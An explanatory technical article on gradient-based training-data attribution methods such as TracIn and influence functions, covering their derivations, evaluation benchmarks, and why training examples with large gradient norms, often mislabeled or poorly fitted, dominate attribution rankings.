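# Outlier and gradient-norm bias in gradient-based training-data attribution

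## How gradient-based attribution scores work and how they are tested

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's behavior on a given input. If an image classifier mistakes a cat for a deer, attribution should identify the training images that contributed to the error. People also use attribution to clean datasets and to trace a model's output back to copyrighted sources. The direct method is to delete an example, retrain the model and measure the difference, but doing this for every example in a large dataset takes too much compute. Gradient-based methods need much less. They compare how training on an example would change the model's parameters with how training on the test input would change them. Each training example gets a score, so users can sort the training set and inspect the highest-scoring examples.

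A known weakness of these scores is that they depend on the size of a training example's gradient as well as its direction. A few examples, often mislabeled, rare or badly fitted, have gradients so large that they can rank at the top for test inputs they have little to do with. Most proposed fixes are small changes to one of a handful of formulas.

### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which can be written as one long vector $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is near zero when the model is confident and right. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises.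 Gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the length of the step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The purpose of this step is to lower the loss on $z$. But all examples share the same parameters, so the loss on a test input $z'$ changes too. For a small step, the change is roughly the slope times the distance moved:

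$$L(z',\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx L(z',\theta) + \nabla L(z',\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta).$$

Putting the first equation into the second gives

$$L(z',\theta) - L(z',\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \eta\,\nabla L(z',\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

A training step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$ by approximately the learning rate $\eta$ times the dot product of their gradients, with an error of order $\eta^2$. Under this approximation, the step reduces the test loss when the gradients point in similar directions, leaves it unchanged when they are at right angles, and increases it when they point in opposing directions. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked the approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps had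 a correlation of 0.978.

### From one step to a score

Training consists of many such steps. TracIn, the method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced, adds up the predicted change over every step $t$ that used $z$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

If each training step uses one example, and the scores are computed from the actual changes in the loss on $z'$ rather than the approximation, the scores of all training examples for $z'$ sum exactly to the total decrease in that loss over training. In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, and each example in the batch gets its own dot product divided by the batch size.

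Replaying a long training run step by step is impractical. TracInCP, the version people use, works from $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and scores every training example at each of them, whether or not the example was in the batch at that moment:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(z',\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

TracInCP also gives identical copies of an example the same score. Under TracIn, their scores can differ by orders of magnitude because the copies usually fall into different batches, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. The choice of checkpoints still matters. Late in training the loss is flat and the gradients are tiny, and in the digit experiment one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with full TracIn better than the last checkpoint did. The derivation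 also assumes plain gradient descent. Pruthi and colleagues expected the checkpoint formula to carry over to other optimizers, but Hammoudeh and Lowd think TracIn would need substantial changes to match an optimizer like Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

Often only the finished model is available, for example when someone has downloaded it from a public platform. One can still compute the final-checkpoint dot product, which many papers list as Grad-Dot. It is one term of the TracInCP sum, computed at the final parameters. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) interprets this score in terms of further training. If the finished model were trained a little further, once with $z$ and once without, the difference in the loss on $z'$ would be proportional to the dot product, to first order. The score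 therefore describes how sensitive the finished model is to $z$, not how much $z$ contributed during training. In the paper's experiments, agreement with actual further training was sometimes high at first, then decayed as the training went on. It was much lower for an image classifier and a text classifier than for small models of tabular data.

The influence function is older and comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. It starts from a model that has reached the minimum of its average training loss, where the gradients of all training examples cancel. Giving $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the other examples push back hard enough to restore it. How far they shift depends on the curvature of the training loss. The Hessian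 $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes that curvature, and the shift per unit of weight is $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples amounts to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted rise in the test loss is

$$L(z',\theta_{-z}) - L(z',\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

where $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without $z$. This is a dot product with the inverse Hessian placed between the two gradients. The inverse enlarges the components along flat directions, where the other examples offer little resistance, and shrinks those along steep ones. With the identity matrix in place of $H$, the plain dot product comes back, up to a constant.

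The derivation requires a strictly convex loss and a model at its minimum, and neural networks normally satisfy neither condition. Inverting $H$ directly is also infeasible because the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical versions approximate the inverse, usually after adding a small constant to the diagonal so that an inverse exists. EK-FAC, a common choice, treats each layer separately. The quality of the approximation matters a lot. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed the inverse more accurately and averaged over several models, which raised the rank correlation with real retraining from 0.25 to 0.6 for a convolutional image classifier.

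With the signs used here, a positive score means that $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$, and a negative score means that it raises it. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes adding weight to $z$ rather than removing it. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. An opponent isn't necessarily faulty, and may even have the same label as $z'$. For example, one harmful training image in Koh and Liang's paper is a 7 that makes their model less sure that another 7 is a 7.

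### Norms and cosine

Every dot product splits into two lengths and an angle. Writing $g$ for the training gradient and $g'$ for the test gradient,

$$g'\cdot g = \lVert g'\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\,\cos(g',g).$$

The gradient norm $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of the gradient and measures how strongly the example pushes on the parameters. The gradient cosine runs from $-1$ to $1$ and depends only on direction. A large norm can make up for a poor match in direction. If the test gradient has norm 1, a training example with norm 2 and cosine 0.6 scores 1.2, while one with norm 40 and cosine 0.05 scores 2.0 and ranks higher, even though its gradient is almost at right angles to the test gradient. The influence function factors in the same way when $H$ is positive definite, but the norms and cosine are computed after multiplying both gradients by $H^{-1/2}$.

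Self-influence is an example's score on its own loss. The score compares the example's gradient $g$ with itself, so the angle is zero and the dot product at a single checkpoint is $\lVert g\rVert^2$. Ranking a training set by single-checkpoint self-influence is therefore the same as ranking it by gradient norm, and it uses no test input.

The test norm behaves differently from the training norm. At a single checkpoint $\lVert g'\rVert$ multiplies the score of every training example by the same number, so it cannot change their order. In TracInCP it can, because it differs from one checkpoint to the next:

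$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(\eta_i\lVert g'_i\rVert\big)\,\lVert g_i\rVert\cos(g'_i,g_i).$$

The factor in brackets weights checkpoint $i$. Suppose two checkpoints have equal learning rates, and $\lVert g_i\rVert\cos(g'_i,g_i)$ is 3 at the first and 1 at the second for training example A, and 1 and then 2 for training example B. If the test gradient has norm 1 at both checkpoints, A leads by 4 to 3. If its norm is 1 and then 4, B leads by 9 to 7. A test input that the model fits early has small gradients from then on, so the early checkpoints largely determine how training examples rank for it.

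### Four kinds of test

Leave-one-out retraining is the most literal check. The experimenter removes one example, retrains the model, and compares the change in test loss with the score. Koh and Liang did this for a simple linear classifier of digits, using the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified test image, and the predicted changes closely matched the real ones. This comparison tests the sizes of the predicted changes as well as their order, whereas a rank correlation tests only the order. Two training runs of a neural network on identical data often differ by more than the effect of removing one example, so the experimenter has to average over many runs. The leave-one-out check in *LoRIF* (2026) used a training set of only 1,024 text sequences, but measuring the effect of removing each of 50 sequences over 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs.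 The 50 were chosen at random, so they represent typical examples well but will include few of the rare ones with extreme gradients. Researchers also disagree about whether the leave-one-out effect is the right target.

Removing a whole group gives a larger signal. In the usual test, sometimes called a brittleness test, researchers pick test inputs that the model classifies correctly, delete the top-ranked training examples for each input, retrain, and check whether the prediction flips. The right examples have to be near the top, but their order within the group and the sizes of their scores do not matter. Some methods favor training examples with the test input's label. To limit that advantage, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) draws the candidates for removal only from that class. Methods that favor examples with large gradient norms may also gain an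 advantage, because deleting examples that matter to the whole model can flip a prediction even if they have no particular connection with the test input. A norm-only control, which ranks training examples by gradient norm and ignores the test input, would show how much of a result comes from this effect.

The standard test is now the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) defined in *TRAK*. To compute it, one draws random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and trains a model on each. For a given test input, one predicts each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs, averaged over test inputs. Park and colleagues say this takes 100 to 500 models, but averaging out training noise multiplies that number. Wang and colleagues,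 for example, trained 5,000 models for a set of 3,072 images.

LDS compares ranks, but the quantities it ranks are sums of scores over subsets, so it depends on the relative sizes of individual scores as well as their order. If one example's score is far larger than all the others, the predictions mostly reflect whether that example is in the subset, and the correlation falls unless the example's real effect is just as dominant. Wang and colleagues also observe that a single outlier score may be enough to ruin the LDS, whereas tests that remove top-ranked examples are less sensitive to outliers. LDS does not check absolute size: multiplying all scores by a hundred leaves it unchanged, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that rank correlation cannot show whether the predicted changes have the correct magnitude. Because LDS requires correct relative sizes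 across the whole training set, it is a good way to look for damage from oversized gradients.

LDS values from different datasets are hard to compare because training noise pulls the score toward zero by different amounts. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) derived the size of this effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let $\lambda$ be the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset. With $R$ training runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, and the rank correlation shrinks similarly. They estimated a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.19 for a language model on a question-answering task. With five runs per subset, a common choice, the factor is about 0.77 for the image classifier and 0.98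 for the language model. Comparing two methods on the same retrained models is safer because the shrinkage is the same for both.

The last kind of test checks whether a method recovers examples already known to matter. It needs less retraining, but *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) cautions that tests tied to one application give only a partial picture of a method's quality. The classic example is finding mislabeled data. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability, trained on the altered data, and ranked the examples by self-influence. The first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for the influence function and one other method. To do well on this test, a method only has to rank mislabeled examples above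 clean ones. The test is also a poor guide to whether a method finds the right examples for a particular test input, because self-influence is essentially a squared gradient norm and the test therefore favors methods that score examples with large gradients highly. Gradient cosine must fail the test because it gives every example a self-influence of exactly 1.

Recovery tests for language models use a test input. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value, so that the model could learn each fact only from the documents that teach it. They then asked about each fact in a format absent from the training documents and computed Recall@N. If $N$ documents teach a fact, Recall@N is the share of them ranked in the top $N$, so it depends on the order of the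 scores and not their sizes. High recall also does not prove that a method measures influence. BM25, a keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, did well throughout because the invented names appear in both the question and the documents.

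## How one training example can lead the ranking for every test input

Take a test gradient $g'$ and two training gradients: $b$, from an example closely related to the test input, and $o$, from an outlier. Suppose both have a positive cosine with $g'$. The norm of $g'$ cancels, and the outlier has the higher dot-product score when

$$\frac{\lVert o\rVert}{\lVert b\rVert} > \frac{\cos(g',b)}{\cos(g',o)}.$$

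The outlier $o$ ranks above $b$ if its gradient is longer by a larger factor than its cosine with the test gradient is smaller. With cosines of 0.3 for $b$ and 0.03 for $o$, the outlier's gradient must be more than ten times as long. Because no cosine exceeds 1, an outlier with a positive cosine ranks above every other example if its gradient is long enough. For example, an outlier with a cosine of 0.03 and a gradient 34 times as long as any other ranks above even a training example whose gradient points exactly along the test gradient. The same condition holds for the influence function, with the parameter shift $H^{-1}g$ in place of each training gradient.

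*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), which ranks training examples by their expected gradient norm, derives a bound showing that an example with a small norm can have only a limited effect on how the model learns the other examples at that point in training. A large norm allows a larger effect, but the effect on a particular test input still depends on the angle between the training example's gradient and the test input's gradient.

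### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains two ordinary examples with gradients A = (0.2, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0.2, 0), and an outlier with gradient O = (1, 1, 3). Three test inputs each have a gradient along a different axis.

| Test gradient | Dot product with A | with B | with O | Cosine with A | with B | with O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 | 0.30 |
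| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | **1** | 0 | **1** | 0.30 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | **3** | 0 | 0 | **0.90** |

O has a norm of $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.32, which is 16.6 times the norm of A. A is only 3.3 times better aligned with the first test input than O is, so the condition holds and O leads. The same is true for the second input, with B in place of A. Ranking by cosine instead puts A first for the first input and B first for the second.

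O still ranks first for the third input under both scores, and would at any length, because A and B have no component along the third axis. If O were shrunk to a fifth of its size, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), it would tie with A and B on the first two inputs and still rank first on the third.

These dot products are correct. One small training step on O would lower the loss on the first test input five times as much as the same step on A. But O ranks first for all three test inputs, so a user learns nothing from its rank about how the first input differs from the other two.

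### Small cosines and unequal norms

Real models have far more than three parameters, and in so many dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in absolute value. A lemma in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) bounds the exceptions. For $N$ random unit vectors, the probability that any pair has a cosine larger than $\nu$ in absolute value is at most

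$$N^2\sqrt{\pi/8}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{d-1}{2}\,\nu^2\right).$$

For 50,000 vectors in 24,234 dimensions (the number of parameters in a very small image classifier), the probability that at least one pair has a cosine above 0.05 is below 0.02%.

Gradients are not random. Simulations in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) show that the cosine of two unrelated vectors falls quickly toward zero as the dimension grows, while two noisy copies of the same vector keep a substantial cosine. That cosine settles near 0.5 if the noise in each copy has the same variance as the shared part, and near 0.1 if the noise has nine times that variance. The model may therefore learn exactly what the test input requires from a training example whose gradient has a low cosine with the test input's gradient, because the training gradient also reflects everything else about the example.

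In high dimensions, an outlier's chance alignment with the test input shrinks just as it does for other training examples. How much longer the outlier's gradient must be to outrank another example depends only on the ratio of their cosines with the test input. In 24,234 dimensions, a chance cosine is about 0.006. If the training set contains an example similar to the test input, with a cosine of 0.5, an outlier at that chance level needs a gradient about 80 times as long to outrank it. If the best available match has a cosine of 0.03, a factor of five is enough. Outliers are therefore most likely to rank first when nothing in the training set closely resembles the test input.

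Gradient norms don't cluster in this way. *Select or Project?* (2026), which compares ways of compressing gradients for explaining language models, uses cosine similarity because gradient magnitudes vary so much between examples that a large one could hide a poor match in direction. In an extreme case from *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026), the largest 0.1% of gradient norms accounted for 99.6% of the average squared norm. That experiment gave its data very uneven importance weights, so norms in ordinary training should usually be less uneven. Still, a spread of one or two orders of magnitude would be enough to produce the ratios above.

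Compressing gradients can make this bias worse. Storing a full gradient for every training example takes a lot of space, so many methods first project gradients onto a smaller number of random directions. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), which concerns attribution in reinforcement learning, puts the resulting error at about 0.09 per cosine for a projection to 128 dimensions, comparable to the signal in its experiments. A dot product multiplies that error by the norms of both gradients. If the test gradient has norm 1 and an outlier with norm 40 is at right angles to it, projection noise alone will typically give the outlier a score of about 3.5 in absolute value, while a perfectly aligned example with norm 1 gets about 1.

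The number of training examples also matters. Ranking gradients by dot product is a case of maximum inner product search, the problem of finding the stored vectors with the largest dot product with a query, which also comes up in recommender systems. In *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2019) computed the exact top ten for 1,000 random queries in each of four collections of vectors representing music, words and images. The longest 5% of the vectors filled between 87.5% and 100% of the top-ten places.

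More surprisingly, this happened even when the norms differed little. In the music collection, the norm at the 95th percentile was only 1.16 times the median, yet the longest 5% of vectors took 89.5% of the places. Liu and colleagues explain this partly by the size of the collections. A slightly longer vector outscores a shorter one only a little more than half the time, but a vector of moderate length must outscore every longer one to rank first, and a large collection has many of them. When they drew smaller samples from one collection, keeping the distribution of norms the same, the longest vectors took a smaller share of the places. Their argument treats the vectors as independent. In real collections, the longest vectors may also point in a direction that many queries share, which would strengthen the bias. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of collection size.

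### Top proponent for some inputs, top opponent for others

A large gradient norm enlarges a score without changing its sign, so an outlier with a small positive cosine can become the top proponent, and one with a small negative cosine can become the top opponent. In the worked example, a fourth test input with gradient (1, 0, −1) would give A a score of 0.2 and O a score of −2. A would be the top proponent, but O would still rank first by absolute value.

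For example, suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabeled "dog". A training step on it raises the probability of "dog" and lowers the probability of "cat" for any input that shares some features with the photograph. The example is then a proponent for many dogs and an opponent for many cats, and its gradient is usually large because the model fits it badly.

A training example with an unusually large gradient can rank first or last for a test input without being especially related to it. Suppose 50,000 training examples have gradients of norm 1 in random directions, and one outlier has a gradient of norm 40, also in a random direction. For a test input with a random gradient, the highest of the 50,000 ordinary scores will be about 4.2 of their standard deviations above zero. The outlier's score has a standard deviation 40 times as large, so it exceeds that maximum whenever it is more than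 about a tenth of its own standard deviation above zero. This happens for about 46% of test inputs, and the outlier has the lowest score for another 46%. These figures are rough, and the true proportions will differ because real gradients share directions.

### Measurements of overlap

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that this happens in trained models. It reports that the influence function kept returning the same few training examples, often mislabeled or unusual ones, for test inputs that had little in common.

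One illustration is a classifier that separates two classes of points in a plane with a straight line. A single outlier was the most influential training example for test points across one large region of the plane. Five other high-loss examples shared the rest, so the top-ranked example for any possible test point was always one of six. Relative influence divides an example's influence on the test input by a measure of its effect on the whole model. Ranking by relative influence shrank the outlier's region, and 65 other examples shared the rest of the plane.

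Barshan and colleagues then measured how much the lists of most influential training examples overlap across test images. They used two models. One was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with a test accuracy of about 92%. The other was a small convolutional network with 24,234 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of about 73%. For each of 10,000 test images, they found the one or five training examples with the most positive influence, then pooled these examples and removed duplicates. The more examples remain, the more specific the lists are to each test image. They also recorded the average probability that the model gave to the labels of the pooled examples, which is low when the model fits them badly. They used two versions of relative influence, one based on the change in the model's parameters and the other on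 the change in its losses.

| Model | Method | Distinct top-1 examples | Distinct top-5 examples | Mean probability, top 1 | Mean probability, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence function | 2,704 | 4,984 | 0.168 | 0.268 |
| | Relative influence (parameters) | 8,582 | 29,317 | 0.929 | 0.922 |
| | Relative influence (losses) | 8,776 | 30,431 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Influence function | 2,279 | 4,869 | 0.431 | 0.511 |
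| | Relative influence (parameters) | 8,264 | 26,381 | 0.918 | 0.910 |
| | Relative influence (losses) | 8,336 | 26,550 | 0.931 | 0.920 |

On MNIST, 2,704 different training examples ranked first under the influence function for at least one test image, and each led for 3.7 images on average. The top-5 lists had 50,000 places, and fewer than 5,000 examples filled them, about ten places each. These averages could hide a much more uneven pattern, in which a few examples lead for hundreds of images and most lead for only one. Even so, the problem in these models was a recurring group of several thousand badly fitted examples, not a single outlier at the top of every list.

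The model fitted the top-ranked MNIST examples badly. It gave their labels an average probability of 0.168, compared with 0.1 for random guessing among ten classes, even though it classified most digits correctly. The contrast was smaller on CIFAR-10 but still clear. These results used the influence function, so placing the inverse Hessian between the two gradients does not by itself remove the effect of outliers.

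The high counts for relative influence show that its lists rarely repeat examples, but a method that returned random examples would do at least as well. MNIST has 60,000 training images. Picking one at random for each of 10,000 test images would produce about 9,200 distinct examples, and picking five for each would produce about 33,900. Relative influence comes fairly close to both figures.

A comparison with nearest neighbors, the training images at the smallest Euclidean distance from the test image, gives some evidence that the new lists are also more relevant. On MNIST, 26% to 35% of the examples chosen by relative influence were also nearest neighbors, depending on the length of the list, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% for the influence function. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 2.6% to 5.6% for relative influence and about 0.7% to 1.2% for the influence function. However, a method could score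 well on this comparison without measuring influence, because resemblance isn't the same as influence.

In the paper's examples, the influence function chose the same high-loss training image as the top proponent for several different test digits. Most of the other digits it returned were ones the model misclassified, although the training set contained images that looked much more like the test image. Relative influence found some of these closer matches. On CIFAR-10, it returned similar-looking dogs for a picture of a dog. For a red truck that the network had mistaken for a car, it returned red cars of a similar shade and shape, which suggests a reason for the mistake.

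A third model, a small recurrent network that reads names letter by letter, predicted the language of origin of surnames, using data on 20,000 surnames from 18 languages. For "Vasyukov", which the network correctly classified as Russian, the influence function returned Tokovoi, Nasikan, Bakai, Mihailutsa, Jugai and Mikhailutsa. All six are labeled Russian, but the network classified them as Japanese. Correcting such a mistake pushes the network toward "Russian" and away from "Japanese", which probably helps a wide range of Russian names a little. Relative influence returned only names ending in "kov", starting with Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov. Barshan and colleagues used only the gradients of the network's last layer for this experiment. They chose the example as an illustration, so it does not show how often the two methods differ this sharply.

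The same problem occurs in much larger models. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) notes that outliers with large gradients appear as common proponents unless the method first scales every gradient to the same length. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that if royalties for generated music followed attribution scores, the same few recordings would receive part of every payment, whatever the model generated. They also found a shared component in scores that ignore gradient norms, so large norms cannot be its only cause.

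### Global and local influence

Barshan and colleagues describe the two kinds of list as reflecting global and local influence. An example has global influence if it affects the model's behavior across most inputs, and local influence if it mainly affects a few related ones. They explain the link to gradient size geometrically. The influence function measures how far the parameter shift caused by an example extends along the test gradient. A very large shift extends some way along many test gradients, while a small one produces a high score only when the test gradient lines up with it.

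However, size is only a proxy for global influence. A large shift in a direction that no other input's gradient shares would change the loss on almost no other input. If the outlier's gradient in the worked example had been (0, 0, 3), it would still have been the longest by far, but the outlier would have led only the third ranking.

Concern about outliers is much older than neural networks. The influence function comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin, and goes back to Louis Jaeckel's 1972 work on the infinitesimal jackknife and Frank Hampel's 1974 paper on the influence curve. Hampel's influence curve describes how far an estimate moves when a data point at a given value receives a little extra weight. The mean moves in proportion to the point's distance from it, without limit, while the median moves by at most a fixed amount. For example,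 changing the last of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 500 moves their mean from 3 to 102 and leaves their median at 3.

A single outlier can distort a least-squares line, just as it can distort the mean. The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd shows a set of points that follow the line $y = 2x$, plus one stray point at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. The stray point turns the fitted line almost perpendicular to the correct one, so the fitted line matches none of the data well.

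This early work involved no test input. It measured influence on the estimate itself, which is global by definition, and statisticians wanted outliers to rank highest because they were looking for them. The modern formula starts from the same quantity, the shift in the parameters, and takes its dot product with a test gradient, so it is still sensitive to outliers. Barshan and colleagues accept that this is useful for debugging, since someone debugging a model may well want to see its high-loss training examples. They object to offering those examples to an end user as the explanation of one particular prediction.

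Targeted attacks on training data are a clear case of local influence. An attacker adds a few malicious examples to the training set to make the model misclassify one chosen input. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the example of a retailer who tries to make a spam filter block a competitor's emails. Such attacks are hard to notice because they barely change the model's overall error rate. The malicious examples can decide one prediction while having almost no effect on the rest, so a method that favors examples with global influence is liable to miss them.

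At the other extreme, the same examples sometimes lead every ranking because they affect every prediction. Wei and colleagues studied a language model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They measured the effects of 50 training examples directly, through actual further training averaged over 100 random seeds. The negative example "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and the positive example "a fresh infusion" had the largest effects on almost all test sentences. The measurement used no gradient scores, so an oversized norm in an attribution formula cannot explain why the same two examples recurred. Wei and colleagues concluded that, among the 50, these two were the most important for learning to classify sentiment in general. The negative one is also hard to classify, because the model has to combine "hits", normally a positive word, with "outnumber".

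## Why poorly fitted examples have large gradients

In Barshan and colleagues' experiments, the influence function kept returning training examples that the model fitted badly. The chain rule of calculus explains why. The parameters affect the loss only through the model's output $a$, so the gradient of an example's loss has two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}.$$

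The error term, $\partial \ell/\partial a$, is the rate at which the loss changes as the output changes. It is large when the output fits the label poorly. The sensitivity term, $\partial a/\partial\theta$, is the rate at which the output changes as each parameter changes. It depends on the input and the current parameters but not on the label, so changing an example's label changes only the error term.

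### Residual and leverage in linear regression

A linear regression predicts $a = \theta\cdot x$. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is $-(y-\theta\cdot x)\,x$, and its norm is

$$\lVert g\rVert = |y-\theta\cdot x|\;\lVert x\rVert.$$

The error term is the residual, the gap between target and prediction, and the sensitivity term is the input. An example can therefore have a large gradient because the model predicts it badly or because its input is large.

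Statisticians pair the residual with leverage, a measure of how unusual an input is compared with the other training inputs. If the rows of a matrix $X$ hold the training inputs, the leverage of example $i$ is $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$, which lies between 0 and 1. Deleting the example and refitting changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta = -(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i},$$

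where $e_i$ is its residual before deletion. Cook's distance, a standard diagnostic that Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, is proportional to $e_i^2h_i/(1-h_i)^2$, so it depends on both quantities. Some earlier methods looked only for the largest residual. The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd explains that this finds the likeliest outlier if outliers come from a shift in the mean of the data. Cook and Weisberg proved in 1982 that under other assumptions, such as a shift in the variance, the likeliest outlier may have a smaller residual than some other point.

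A small example shows how the two factors interact. A line through the origin, fitted by least squares to four identical points at $x=1$, $y=1$ and an outlier at $x=10$, $y=0$, has slope $4/104$, or about 0.038. The outlier's residual is only 0.38 in absolute value, compared with 0.96 for each ordinary point, because the outlier has pulled the line close to itself. But its input is ten times as large, so its gradient has norm 3.8, four times that of any other point.

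Without the outlier, the slope would be 1 and the line would miss the outlier by 10. The outlier's leverage $h$ is $100/104$, so including it in the fit multiplies its residual by $1-h = 1/26$. The influence function omits the division by $1-h$, so it predicts that deleting the outlier would raise the slope by 0.037, but the actual increase is 0.96. The loss is strictly convex and the model is at its minimum, so the influence function's assumptions hold. The influence function still underestimates the outlier's effect because it uses the residual after the outlier has changed the fit.

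### The error term in classification

If a two-class logistic regression model gives probability $p$ to an example's label, the error term has size $1-p$, and the gradient norm is $(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$ for an input $x$. A mislabeled example whose label gets probability 0.01 has an error of 0.99, while a well-fitted example whose label gets probability 0.999 has an error of 0.001. If their inputs have the same norm, the mislabeled example's gradient norm is 990 times as large.

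This error can never exceed 1, whereas a residual in linear regression has no limit. The imbalance therefore comes mostly from well-fitted examples, whose gradients become tiny. If the mislabeled example's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss doubles but its gradient grows by only 1%. If the well-fitted example's probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, its gradient shrinks to a tenth. During training, a mislabeled example can rise in the ranking without any growth in its own gradient, because the other examples' gradients shrink as the model fits them better.

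With more than two classes, the error term is a vector equal to the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. A language model has one such error vector for every token it predicts. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient norm equals the length of the error vector times the length of the features entering that layer. In Barshan and colleagues' MNIST model, which had only this layer, the examples that the influence function ranked first had an average error of 0.83 on the labeled class, compared with about 0.07 for those that relative influence ranked first.

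In the earlier layers of a deep network, the loss gradient is the sum of the gradients of the class outputs, each multiplied by the error on its class. These terms can reinforce or partly cancel each other, so the total norm is not a simple product.

### When a lower loss means a smaller error

Hammoudeh and Lowd, in their paper on renormalized influence, prove a general result for models with a single output. Their Theorem 4.1 requires a loss function $\ell(a)$ that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that is either even, meaning $\ell(a)=\ell(-a)$, or monotonically decreasing. Then

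$$\ell(a) < \ell(a') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |\ell'(a)| < |\ell'(a')|.$$

Of any two outputs, the one with the lower loss also has the smaller error term.

If $a$ counts as positive when it favors the correct label, the logistic loss decreases as $a$ grows, so a lower loss means a larger $a$. The loss is strictly convex, so its slope rises with $a$. Because the slope of a decreasing function is never positive, it gets closer to zero as it rises. The squared loss is symmetric around its minimum at zero when $a$ is the prediction minus the target, so replacing every $a$ with $-|a|$ changes neither the loss nor the size of its slope. The squared loss is decreasing for $a \le 0$, so the same argument applies.

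Some robust loss functions limit the effect of outliers by not being strictly convex. Huber's loss, for example, is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so a worse fit no longer increases the error term once the residual passes a chosen threshold.

The theorem covers only the error term. A large enough sensitivity term can still reverse the order of the full gradient norms. This happened in the linear regression above, where the outlier had the smallest loss but the largest gradient norm.

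Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the ordering usually holds for multiclass losses but has exceptions. Compare two predictions:

| Probability of the labeled class | Remaining probability | Loss | Length of the error vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 on one other class | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.35 | 0.01 on each of 65 other classes | 1.05 | 0.65 |

The second prediction has the higher loss but the shorter error vector. Its labeled class contributes slightly more error, 0.65 instead of 0.60, but its remaining probability is spread over many classes, which adds almost nothing to the length. This spread doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on the probability of the labeled class.

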